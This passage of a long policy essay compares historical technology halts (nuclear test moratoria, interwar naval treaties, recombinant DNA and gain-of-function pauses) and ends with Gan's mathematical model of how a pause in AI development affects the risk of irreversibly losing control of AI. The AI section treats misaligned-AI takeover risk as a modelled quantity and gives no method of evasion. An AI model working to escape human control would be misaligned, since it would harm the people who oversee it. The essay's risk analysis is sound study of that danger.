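Eisenhower had already met this kind of resistance in July 1955, when he proposed that the two countries fly over each other's territory to check that neither was preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected this plan, known as Open Skies, two weeks later. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), which covers both this proposal and the test moratorium, recommends verification that is intrusive enough to detect cheating in time, but not so intrusive that it becomes a way of collecting intelligence. This may have been impossible for test preparations in 1962, because the places an inspector would have needed to see held the most valuable secrets.

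In his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (29 March 1962), Kennedy said the United States considered it essential to have an international organisation with seismic stations and the power to carry out a limited number of inspections to determine whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. These inspections would again have come after the event. The 1963 treaty left each country to monitor the others by its own means. The main American protection against another secretly prepared series of tests was the standing readiness to test that the military chiefs had demanded.

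### How test sites are watched now

Explosions have become much harder to hide. In 1958, experts set their threshold for underground tests at five kilotons. In 2003, Burr and Montford wrote that monitoring had a high probability of detecting a test above one kiloton in any environment.

Preparations are also much easier to see. By 1990 the United States was watching the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur with satellite pictures, intercepted signals, human agents and open sources, according to the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified documents. The United States also kept a close watch on the Russian site at Novaya Zemlya, even after Russia had stopped testing. Private analysts can now do some of this work with commercial satellite pictures. By 2023 such pictures showed recent construction, including new tunnels, at Novaya Zemlya, Lop Nur and the American site in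 Nevada.

A tunnel at a test site may be for something other than a nuclear test. In Nevada, the United States carries out *subcritical experiments*, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These serve a similar purpose to the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961, and the government considers them compatible with a halt to testing. From above, the heaps of rock, power lines and trucks look much the same whether the tunnel is for one of these experiments or for a nuclear test.

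A government may also build so that it can test quickly if a rival does. Because it has not decided to test, even full access to its sites would not show what it will do. The American agencies described the Soviet preparations of early 1961 as contingent in this way. Such building can spread, since each government can cite the other's new tunnels as a reason to dig its own. Later signs, such as instrument cables running to a particular shaft, are easier to interpret, but by the time they appear only weeks may be left to respond.

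## Other technologies that were halted and resumed

The tests of 1961 and 1962 are a single case, and what they show depends on the baseline. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for other cases and concluded that technologies do not generally catch up after an interruption.

### Several hundred graphs and one near match

Heninger used two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological jumps has 21 case studies, most of which track record performances. He looked through several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then a steep climb back to the trend, and looked into the causes when he found that shape. He counted a case as overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the halt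 and better inputs had driven the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The land speed record came closest to catching up with its earlier trend after a pause. It stood at about 370 miles per hour when the Second World War began, reached 394 in 1947 and then did not change for 16 years. Meanwhile, engineers were developing jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could rarely get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In August 1963 a jet-powered car reached 407 miles per hour, and by November 1965 the record was 601. This was still just short of the trend that Heninger fitted to the years 1920 to 1940, and the record then levelled off again.

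The record rose by almost half in 27 months, a fairly dramatic partial catch-up that came from jet engines, which had improved for other reasons. Heninger gives this example little weight because few people were trying to break the record. The most expensive record cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most. He thinks that if more had depended on the record, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner, and the rise would have been smoother.

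Prohibition in the United States was a real ban that lasted from 1920 to 1933. During that time, American industrial methods improved and foreign brewers and distillers kept working, so legal producers could have restarted at much lower cost. Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after, only estimates of consumption, which was lower after Prohibition than before. These estimates don't suggest a sudden fall in cost, but people also had less money to spend in 1933, so consumption is a weak test of whether costs fell.

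Heninger uses American nuclear power to show how strange the overhang argument would sound in another field. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold. If costs fell to where the old trend would have taken them, they would drop about a millionfold, which nobody predicts. But that trend covers only 1963 to 1966, and Heninger accepts that it would probably have flattened anyway.

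Several commenters on the survey thought his examples supported the opposite conclusion. One would have preferred the summary to be that only one case matched, and only barely. Another argued that nuclear power does have an overhang of a sort, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. After deregulation, they expected slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster growth. A third pointed to deep learning, where researchers have often beaten records soon after a hardware upgrade by running methods that the old machines could not handle.

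A more basic weakness of the sample is that most of the several hundred graphs cover technologies that nobody interrupted, so they can't show what follows an interruption. To answer the question, we need to know how many outside interruptions the collections contain and how many of those led to faster growth. Heninger reports one that did but doesn't say how many didn't. He mentions many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, without giving their causes. His survey is good evidence that a halt followed by catch-up is rare, but that may be largely because halts are rare.

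### The battleship holiday

Readers pressed hardest on the naval treaties between the world wars. Heninger found figures for total naval tonnage that seemed to show overhang for the United States, and perhaps Italy, but for none of the other great powers. The blogger who writes Naval Gazing then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with supply ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The dates when navies began building particular battleships are much more reliable.

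Under the Washington treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy scrapped many large warships and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty limited each *capital ship*, meaning a battleship or battlecruiser, to 35,000 tons and capped each navy's total tonnage. In 1930 the three largest navies extended the pause in construction to the end of 1936. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which required two years' notice, so every navy knew in advance when the limits would end.

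Japan prepared most thoroughly, partly by building ships that it could convert. The 1930 treaty allowed Japan almost no more cruisers with eight-inch guns, so it built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns in turrets that it could later replace. Shipyards installed eight-inch guns in 1939 and 1940, and the navy put some of the old turrets on its new battleships. Between 1940 and 1944, Japan converted five tenders, built to support submarines and seaplanes, into aircraft carriers. Japan also had to disarm the battleship Hiei and use it for training, but it kept much of the equipment and began rebuilding the ship for combat in late 1936.

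Some of these preparations worked badly. The first Mogamis carried so much on such light hulls that trials and a typhoon in 1935 strained them, and shipyards had to strengthen the whole class. Converting one of the submarine tenders took about a year.

Designers also used the holiday to plan new ships. Japan began designing the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, in 1934 and laid the first keel in November 1937. A new treaty in 1936 limited guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 if Japan refused to accept the limit, so American designers planned the North Carolina class to fit either size. They chose 16-inch guns in 1937, when it was too late to redesign the armour to resist 16-inch shells. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the holiday, and three more by the end of July.

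The treaty set a capital ship's working life at 20 years, so a navy at its ceiling would normally replace a twentieth of its tonnage each year. The table uses this rate as a baseline and gives tonnages as designed. The second column leaves out two ships that Britain could start in 1922 under an exception. The last column subtracts three years of replacement at the baseline rate from the tonnage each navy began.

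| Navy | Treaty ceiling (thousand tons) | Replacement missed, 1922–36 | Begun, 1937–39 | Part of the gap made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525 | 324 | 255 | 54% |
| United States | 525 | 394 | 175 | 24% |
| Japan | 315 | 236 | 128 | 34% |

On this baseline, all three navies partly caught up in three years. Britain never finished two of its seven ships, and without them its share falls to 30%. But the baseline may be too high or too low. Most of the ships that survived the treaty were fairly new in 1922, so few would have needed replacing before the 1930s, and some of the building after 1936 was ordinary replacement. The treaty had also interrupted an arms race. The American programme of 1916 alone called for 16 capital ships, and the missed tonnage would be far larger if that race had continued.

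The enormous American expansion began only in July 1940, after the fall of France, when Congress authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships, two and a half times the old ceiling for battleships. One reader of Heninger's survey argued that this expansion was the overhang. The United States entered the war with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more, and aircraft had improved throughout the holiday. On this view, Japanese planners could not cope with such sudden growth in the American fleet. The naval blogger replied that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The timing supports the blogger, since the surge began three and a half years after the limits lapsed. Still, better aircraft made each new carrier more useful than one built in 1925.

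The holiday also destroyed capacity. British steelmakers had so few orders for armour plate that Britain had to buy some from Czechoslovakia in the late 1930s. The main turrets of Prince of Wales, one of the two ships begun on New Year's Day, repeatedly failed against the German battleship Bismarck in May 1941. Rushed completion and a complicated design probably explain those failures better than lost skill, but Britain had designed few heavy turrets since the early 1920s. The navies had stored mainly plans and convertible hulls, which saved them time at the start of the race. The number of ships they eventually built depended on money, shipyards and the war.

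### A long halt with a research budget

American nuclear weapons differ from the other cases because the government has spent heavily since 1992 to preserve the ability that the halt in testing might have destroyed. The policy goes back to the 1963 test ban treaty, when the military chiefs asked for four safeguards: readiness to resume the banned tests, an active underground test programme, strong laboratories and better monitoring. Underground tests kept the designers and crews in practice for the next 29 years, so readiness to resume mattered only for the tests that the treaty banned.

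In 1992 Congress stopped the underground tests as well. Under the law, the prohibition would lapse if another country tested after September 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since done so, and the American halt now depends on each president's choice to continue it. President Clinton kept a version of the 1963 safeguards when he sought a complete test ban in the 1990s, but a research programme called stockpile stewardship had to replace the underground tests.

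U.S. scientists simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers, study how plutonium ages, and carry out subcritical experiments in Nevada. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the United States had carried out 34 of these experiments by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, requested $4.57 billion for weapons research and engineering in its 2027 budget, 38% more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

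In 1993 President Clinton set the time for resuming underground nuclear tests at 24 to 36 months after a president's order. In his 2022 order, President Biden assumed that a test of an existing weapon with limited instruments would take 36 months to prepare and face no legal obstacles. Test readiness has had no separate budget line since 2010, and the laboratories are meant to maintain it through their other experiments.

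A much cruder test could come sooner. According to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons industry, a simple test would take six to ten months. Drew Walter, a Pentagon official, also gave a timeline of months in Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*. A source told CNN in November 2025 that scientifically useful data would take at least 36 months, and lawsuits could add more. The source said the government could probably "make the ground shake" sooner, but only as a political signal. The first American test of September 1961, arranged in two weeks, was such a signal.

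The longer preparation times reflect regulation as well as lost skill. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2012 National Academies study found that environmental and safety rules would delay a resumption of testing more than technical work or restoring equipment would. A president could waive many of those rules by declaring a national emergency. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted to cut the preparation time to six months. If the National Academies study is right, much of that reduction could come from changing the rules rather than drilling holes in advance.

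### What grew, what decayed and who would gain

The laboratories have become far better at calculating what happens inside a nuclear weapon and at measuring compressed plutonium. By most accounts they have learned enough to do without nuclear tests. Marvin Adams, who ran the NNSA's weapons programmes under Biden, told reporters that subcritical experiments and related work could supply the information the laboratories needed.

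Experience of full tests has had no such substitute. A designer who was 30 at the last American test was 64 in 2026. The people who drilled the shafts, sealed them and ran the instruments have aged just as much, and the leak of September 1961 showed how badly a test can go after even a short gap. Research funding also did not preserve the ability to manufacture plutonium cores, which the United States largely lost after its main plant stopped making them in 1989, for reasons that had little to do with the halt. The NNSA now hopes to make 80 a year as close to 2030 as possible.

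Untested designs may be accumulating too. The NNSA is modernising seven types of warhead at once and has begun a programme to design and build prototypes quickly. Some analysts worry that new designs could create pressure for tests, because the more a design differs from tested ones, the more its designers rely on calculation. In 1958 Bethe's group expected a temporary halt to testing to create a similar backlog of untested designs.

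Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks that Russia and China would gain most from a return to testing. As the Congressional Research Service summarises the argument, the United States has far more test data and much better computational tools, and new tests would let Russia and China catch up. The United States conducted 1,030 of the 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945, according to Giacomo, in *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) also expected other countries to follow an American test and learn from it.

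The argument assumes that countries learn less from each further test than from the one before. That is plausible for tests that check familiar designs but less certain for unfamiliar ones, since a laboratory with better simulations might learn more from each explosion and have more untested ideas to try. But even if the United States gained more knowledge in total, its lead could shrink if its rivals learned things it already knew.

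### The call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. When asked whether this meant explosions, he told reporters they would find out soon (Fortune, 2025). Days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that he did not expect explosive tests (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). In October President Putin had said that Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

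No programme of explosive tests followed. The April 2026 budget request had no line for testing nuclear weapons, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). In May, Wright said explosive tests were unnecessary but acknowledged that the president could order one, as Exchange Monitor's *Wright* (2026) reported.

The dispute has since moved to very small explosions. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a low-yield test at Lop Nur in June 2020. In *The CTBT at 30*, a speech on 9 October 2026, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said the available seismic data were inconclusive. He described a return to American testing as still only a threat. The 1996 treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but it has not entered into force, partly because the United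 States and China have not ratified it.

In the autumn the American government looked for ways to settle such questions. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that it was pressing for the United States and China to let each other see their nuclear sites. After Trump met Xi Jinping and Putin in November, the three countries agreed to hold talks on preventing nuclear proliferation, according to AP's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026).

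The year since Trump's announcement shows that a president can call for an end to a halt without releasing much latent capability. The laboratories have not had to turn 33 years of calculation into tested weapons, so it is still unknown how quickly they could. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia and China can also resume testing, so their timetables matter as well as the American one.

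### Two pauses in biology

In a July 1974 letter, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first kind might spread antibiotic resistance or toxins among bacteria, and the second used DNA from animal viruses. The biologists urged only caution about a third kind, and other work continued. Heninger describes this as a ban on all recombinant DNA work, which overstates its scope.

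The halt ended in February 1975 with a conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists agreed to match the safety precautions to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists could resume most of the work under the new rules, but some experiments remained off limits.

Output then grew very fast. Researchers made a human hormone in bacteria in 1977 and human insulin in 1978, and insulin made this way reached American patients in the early 1980s. This growth does not show that the pause had stored up capability. Scientists had first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972, so there was no earlier trend to return to, and a new field grows quickly from a tiny base with or without a pause. Fast methods of reading DNA also arrived in 1977 and would have sped up the work anyway.

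The race for insulin shows more about the effects of the new rules than about the pause before them. The rules redirected effort towards a method they restricted less. Genentech built its insulin genes chemically, which avoided the strict precautions for natural human DNA. A Harvard group that wanted to use the natural gene took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978.

The second pause began in October 2014, when the American government stopped funding certain *gain-of-function* experiments, which might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. Scientists could still study the viruses in other ways, and the pause did not apply to privately funded or foreign laboratories.

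The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals. By early 2019, two influenza projects had passed the review. The pause had still affected 11 projects when it ended, so two approvals in more than a year do not look like a burst. However, the numbers are small, and some researchers may have redesigned their experiments to avoid the review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

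Neither pause gives much evidence about what a full release would have done, because in both cases officials or scientists replaced a temporary halt with lasting controls.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What stopped | What went on | How it ended | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in the United States, 1920–33 | Legal production and sale | Industrial progress; production abroad | Repeal | Unknown; consumption was lower than before |
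| Battleships, 1922–36 | Nearly all new construction | Design; aircraft; building of smaller ships | Limits lapsed after Japan gave notice | Partial, about a quarter to a half of the missed tonnage in three years |
| Land speed record, 1939–63 | Most progress on the record | Development of military jet engines | Jet engines became available | Partial, within about two years |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | All American and Soviet tests | Design; missiles; production of fissile material | The Soviet Union resumed | Soviet tests probably overshot; American tests at most returned to trend |
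| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Other genetic research | Agreed precautions, then guidelines | Fast growth, but no earlier trend to compare it with |
| American nuclear tests since 1992 | All explosive tests | Simulation; subcritical experiments | Has not ended | Unknown |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Some federally funded virus experiments | Other virus research; work abroad | Case-by-case review | None visible |

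In all three cases with visible catch-up, somebody kept improving the main inputs for another purpose, such as aircraft for war or missiles that needed warheads. Once the obstacle was gone, people could use those inputs immediately, without a reviewer's permission. Where a new approval system replaced the halt, as in biology, any burst was either small or indistinguishable from ordinary growth.

The effect of rivalry is harder to separate from that of stored capability. In the naval and nuclear cases, governments that feared each other spent heavily as soon as they could, and they would have done so even with fewer stored plans. No such threat drove the development of jet cars, yet their speed rose faster than the battleship fleets recovered. This suggests that a stored input can produce a burst of progress without an arms race, at least where one component matters as much as an engine does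 to a car.

How quickly people can use the capability they accumulated during a halt seems to matter at least as much as how long the halt lasted. The Soviet Union had less than three years to accumulate designs but produced the largest burst of tests, while the navies had 15 years and made up only part of their loss. A warship takes years to build, whereas a test range with stockpiled devices can fire several in a week.

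### Halts that never ended

A study of catch-up can only use halts that ended, and those may not be typical. The party with the most to gain from resuming has the strongest reason to end a halt. Japan left the naval treaties when it had ships it wanted to build, and the Soviet Union resumed testing when it had warheads it wanted to try. If half of all halts built up a large store of latent capability, and parties ended 60% of those but only 30% of the rest, then two-thirds of the halts that ended would have a large store behind them.

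The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Governments may end a halt because the technology turned out to be less dangerous or less important than they had thought, as happened with some of the recombinant DNA rules. They may also extend a halt because they fear a jump in capability when it ends, and the extension makes any eventual jump larger. Historians who study only completed halts would therefore miss the largest stores of latent capability.

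Temporary halts often become long-term. In March 2011 Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Restrictions on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes have lasted for decades in many countries. Heninger points out that the coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. Technologies like these may have considerable stored capability, but nobody has measured it because it has not been released.

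## Models of AI progress after a pause

A modeler can choose how fast a technology's inputs grow during a halt, which historians have to estimate, and then work out what happens when the halt ends. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does this for AI. His model covers the time between two milestones from the AI Futures Project. The first is AI that can fully automate software engineering, and the second is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. He assumes that an unregulated lab working at full speed gets from the first to the second in 18 months.

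### From compute to capability

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and *t* is the number of months since the first. The lab's total compute is

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀e^(*Gt*),

where *K*₀ is its compute at the start and *G* is the growth rate. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months. This growth doesn't depend on what the lab does, so it continues through a pause.

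The lab spends a share *x* of its compute on making models more capable, which at full speed is a half. Capability then rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*)(*xK*)^ε.

φ(*F*) is the research productivity of a model with capability *F*. It rises with *F* because better models help researchers more. With the same compute, research at the second milestone is ten times as fast as at the first. The exponent ε, which Gan sets to ½, is the *elasticity* of research speed with respect to compute.

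The term (*xK*)^ε is the lab's research capacity. Compute quadruples in a year, so research capacity doubles. Over 18 months it grows 2.8-fold, and with the tenfold gain from better models, research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. The lab therefore takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to finish.

The model includes a compute overhang but no algorithmic overhang, because *x* is zero during a pause and nobody discovers methods to apply later. The lab also loses no staff or skills in that time.

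### When development ends

To find the dates after a pause, put everything that depends on capability on one side of the equation:

d*F*/φ(*F*) = (*xK*₀)^ε e^(γ*t*) d*t*, where γ = ε*G*.

Time does not appear on the left side, so reaching a given level takes the same total research whenever the lab does it. If the share *x* is constant, the research completed between two dates is proportional to the change in e^(γ*t*).

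Suppose the lab stops at month *z* for δ months. Call the date at which it would have reached some later level *t*₀, and the date at which it now reaches that level *t*ₚ. The research still needed at month *z* was proportional to e^(γ*t*₀) − e^(γ*z*). The lab now does the same amount between month *z* + δ and month *t*ₚ. Setting the two equal gives

e^(γ*t*ₚ) = e^(γ*t*₀) + *C*, where *C* = e^(γ(*z*+δ)) − e^(γ*z*).

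*C* represents the research the lab would have done during the pause and must now make up.

In the scenario, research capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γ*t*) is 2^(*t*/12). For a 12-month pause at the start, *C* = 2 − 1 = 1. Without a pause, the lab finishes at month 18, when 2^(*t*/12) reaches 2.83. With the pause, it finishes at month 23.2, when 2^(*t*/12) reaches 3.83. Development takes 11.2 months after the restart, compared with 18 months without a pause.

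Measuring research in months of work at the lab's initial research capacity gives the same result. The whole period takes 31.7 months of work, of which the paused year would have supplied 17.3. Between months 18 and 23, growing compute lets the lab do 2.8 to 3.8 months of work per calendar month, so it makes up the missing 17.3 months of work in 5.2 calendar months.

If compute also stays constant during the pause, the lab restarts with what it had before, progresses at its old pace, and reaches every level a year late. The table gives the dates for four levels under Gan's formulas, in months from the start.

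| Capability | No pause | 12-month pause, compute grows | 12-month pause, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 18.4 | 23.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 21.1 | 27.1 |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 23.2 | 30.0 |

The lab catches up only partially. *C* is always positive, so the lab reaches no capability level earlier than it would have without the pause, but the delay shrinks from 12 months to about five. The lab moves twice as fast just after the restart as it does on the full-speed path at the same capability, and 1.35 times as fast at the end. The time it spends in the upper half of the capability range falls from 2.9 months to 2.1.

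A real pause might fall between the two cases if chip orders dropped. If compute grew at half its usual rate during the pause and at its full rate afterward, development would end at month 26.4.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan studies the risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. In his model the risk has two sources. *State hazard*, *h*(*F*), is the danger per month of having a model of capability *F* in the world. *Step hazard*, *k*(*F*), is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The danger at any moment is

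λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) d*F*/d*t*]e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding λ up over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed Gan sets this probability to 75%, which corresponds to *H* = 1.386, and he splits the danger evenly between the two sources. Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), uses the same split.

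To see what speed does by itself, suppose safety research achieves nothing, so *S* stays at zero. If the lab never stops, the total is then

*H* = ∫*h*(*F*)*t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫*k*(*F*) d*F*,

where *t*′(*F*) is the time spent per unit of capability. A faster lab spends less time at each level, which reduces the first term. The second term is the same at any speed, because the lab takes the same steps.

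A pause adds danger while the lab waits but removes some afterwards, because the lab passes through later levels more quickly. For a 12-month pause at the start, waiting adds only 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 to *H*, because the first model is not very dangerous. Faster progress later removes 0.201, or 29% of the total state hazard. *H* therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 70.3%, even though nobody has learned anything. The overhang makes the pause safer in this scenario. If compute is frozen too, the pause only adds waiting time, and the probability rises to 75.7%.

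The benefit disappears if the lab already has a more dangerous model when it pauses. Gan finds that the two effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and that a later pause raises the risk. At month 15, the lab's current model is about 22 times as dangerous per month as the first one. A year-long pause starting then adds about 0.62 to *H* and subtracts only about 0.25 afterwards, so the probability rises by 7.7 percentage points.

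The benefit of an early pause also depends on danger rising steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous per month, any pause would add risk, because development would take longer overall. Steady slowing does worse than an early pause because the lab spends longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones. One of Gan's rules cuts the share of compute for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, so development ends at month 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

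### If faster steps are more dangerous

The early pause lowers risk only because the danger of a step doesn't depend on how quickly the lab takes it. People who worry about overhang usually believe that ten steps taken in a month are more dangerous than ten taken in a year. Gan acknowledges that his result could reverse if they are right.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how the speed of technological progress in general affects total risk. In the part of the model where danger comes from steps in technology, the danger per month is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress also takes fewer months to cover a given range of technology, so the total danger over that range is proportional to speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, just as six pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette are as dangerous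 in an hour as in a week. Faster progress reduces the total danger if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1.

Gan's step hazard has ζ = 1. If ζ were 2 and the step hazard at full speed stayed the same, taking a step twice as fast would double its danger. In his scenario, the faster steps after a 12-month pause at the start would then add 0.287 to *H*, more than the 0.173 the pause had removed, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 77.7%. The pause stops being beneficial when ζ is about 1.6. With ζ = 2, freezing compute during the pause would be safer than letting it grow, because the lab would restart at its old pace and the risk would rise only to 75.7%.

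The realistic value is hard to determine. Some dangers of a new model probably don't depend on how recently the last one came out. Others do, because the same few people evaluate every model, and with half the time they may miss more than half of the faults.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a good policy response can raise the threshold at which speed increases total risk. A government that weighs costs and benefits well spends more on safety when progress is fast, so ζ may have to be well above 1. They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it lets one safety measure cover several risky developments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same however many risky experiments are under way, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Their result also assumes that policy is close to the best available, which is optimistic for the months after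 a pause collapses.

In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because existing technologies are already dangerous, progress can bring solutions, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. This is an argument against permanently stopping technological growth in general. It doesn't show that a sudden burst in one technology is safe, since a burst gives society little time to become richer or more careful.

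### How much extra compute speeds up research

The elasticity ε determines how much the lab's stored-up compute speeds up research. With *n* times the compute, research is *n*^ε times as fast. Davidson expects compute to grow a hundredfold under the plan he criticises, which would make research 10 times as fast if ε is 0.5 and 25 times as fast if it is 0.7.

The next table keeps Gan's other assumptions, including 18 months at full speed and compute that doubles every six months. At that rate, compute takes 40 months to grow a hundredfold.

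| Elasticity | Speed-up from 100 times the compute | Time to finish after a 12-month pause | Time to finish after a 40-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 13.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 11.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 10.0 months | 1.5 months |

The elasticity makes only a few months' difference after a one-year pause, but after a long pause it determines whether people have most of a year or about six weeks to react. Any confident prediction about the end of a long pause therefore depends on a number that is hard to know.

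One objection to the larger figures is that compute is not the only input to research. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, a lab with a hundred times the chips can run many more experiments at once, but it still has to wait a week to build on the results. Suppose this waiting initially takes up a tenth of research time. If everything else became 25 times as fast, research as a whole would be only 7.4 times as fast, and no amount of compute could make it more than 10 times as fast.

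A constant elasticity leaves out this limit. It may be a reasonable approximation for the fourfold growth of a one-year pause but a poor one for hundredfold growth. A lab could make the limit matter less by using spare compute to shorten some waits. For example, it could spread a training run over more chips, or test many ideas at once so that it needs fewer rounds.

### Starting late at the old pace

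The same equations yield the replay identity, by which a lab that waits a year can repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If the lab begins τ months late and reduces its research share from *x*₀ to *x*₀e^(−*Gτ*), then *u* months after the restart its research compute is

*x*₀e^(−*Gτ*)*K*(τ + *u*) = *x*₀*K*(*u*),

which is exactly what it would have had at the same stage without the delay. The result holds for any elasticity and any φ, because the lab uses the same amount of compute at each capability level as before. It needs only compute that keeps growing and a lab that is willing, or obliged, to leave most of it out of capability research.

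Gan uses the identity to design a policy he calls learn-then-replay. For the first year the lab puts all its compute into safety research. It then repeats the 18-month path with 12.5% of its compute for capability and 87.5% for safety. If safety research is as productive as he assumes in his main case, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%. The policy keeps the danger under the monthly limit he sets as long as productivity is at least 69% of that level, at which point the probability of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, a loss of 13% of the value of services over five years.

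In a milder version, seven and a half months of learning are followed by a replay that allocates 21% of compute to capability, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This reduces services over five years by 4.1% and leaves an 8% risk in the main case.

The case for replaying the old path after a pause, rather than catching up, depends on either useful safety research or steps that are more dangerous when taken faster. Gan compares two 12-month pauses in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety. The risk is 15% if the lab pauses at once and then replays the old path, and 20% if it pauses at month 1.5 and then returns to its full research share. The slower restart gives safety research more time before the lab reaches the dangerous levels. But if safety research achieves nothing, replaying only adds waiting and leaves the risk at 75.7%, while returning at full share after an immediate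 pause cuts it to 70.3%.

The model's results also partly resolve the dispute about whether to pause early or late. In the main case an immediate pause is best, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. But if half of what researchers learn also stops being useful as models change, the best start moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. Both conditions favour waiting, but the gain is small compared with the benefit of pausing at all.

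### Where the numbers come from

These probabilities rest on judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, as does an estimate that a regime of independent risk assessments would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause with compute frozen and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. By this calculation, a month of safety research with the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan calls it the central unknown of the problem.

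He also chooses the elasticity, the even split between the two kinds of danger and the steep rise of danger with capability as illustrations. He has more evidence for the growth of compute, citing research showing that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But that research covers training runs in a growing industry, not the total compute of a lab that has been told to stop.

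Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. If all the danger were scaled down so that the risk at full speed was 25%, the benefit of the early pause would fall from 4.7 points to 2.7. The pause would still help, because the danger it adds and the danger it removes would shrink in the same proportion.

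The timetable affects the results more. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the early pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points when nothing is learned, and a pause can begin as late as month 30 without raising the risk. Published forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model have medians of 9 to 18 months for this period, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Even a regulator who knew the right formula would therefore not know whether month 13 was too late to pause.

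## What measurements of AI progress say about stored algorithms and chips

Gan's model includes no algorithmic overhang and takes the growth of compute as given. How much latent capability a real pause would store depends on whether researchers could keep finding better methods without larger training runs, and on whether anyone would keep paying for chips. Measurements from the AI industry are relevant to both questions.

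### Methods that pay off only at large scale

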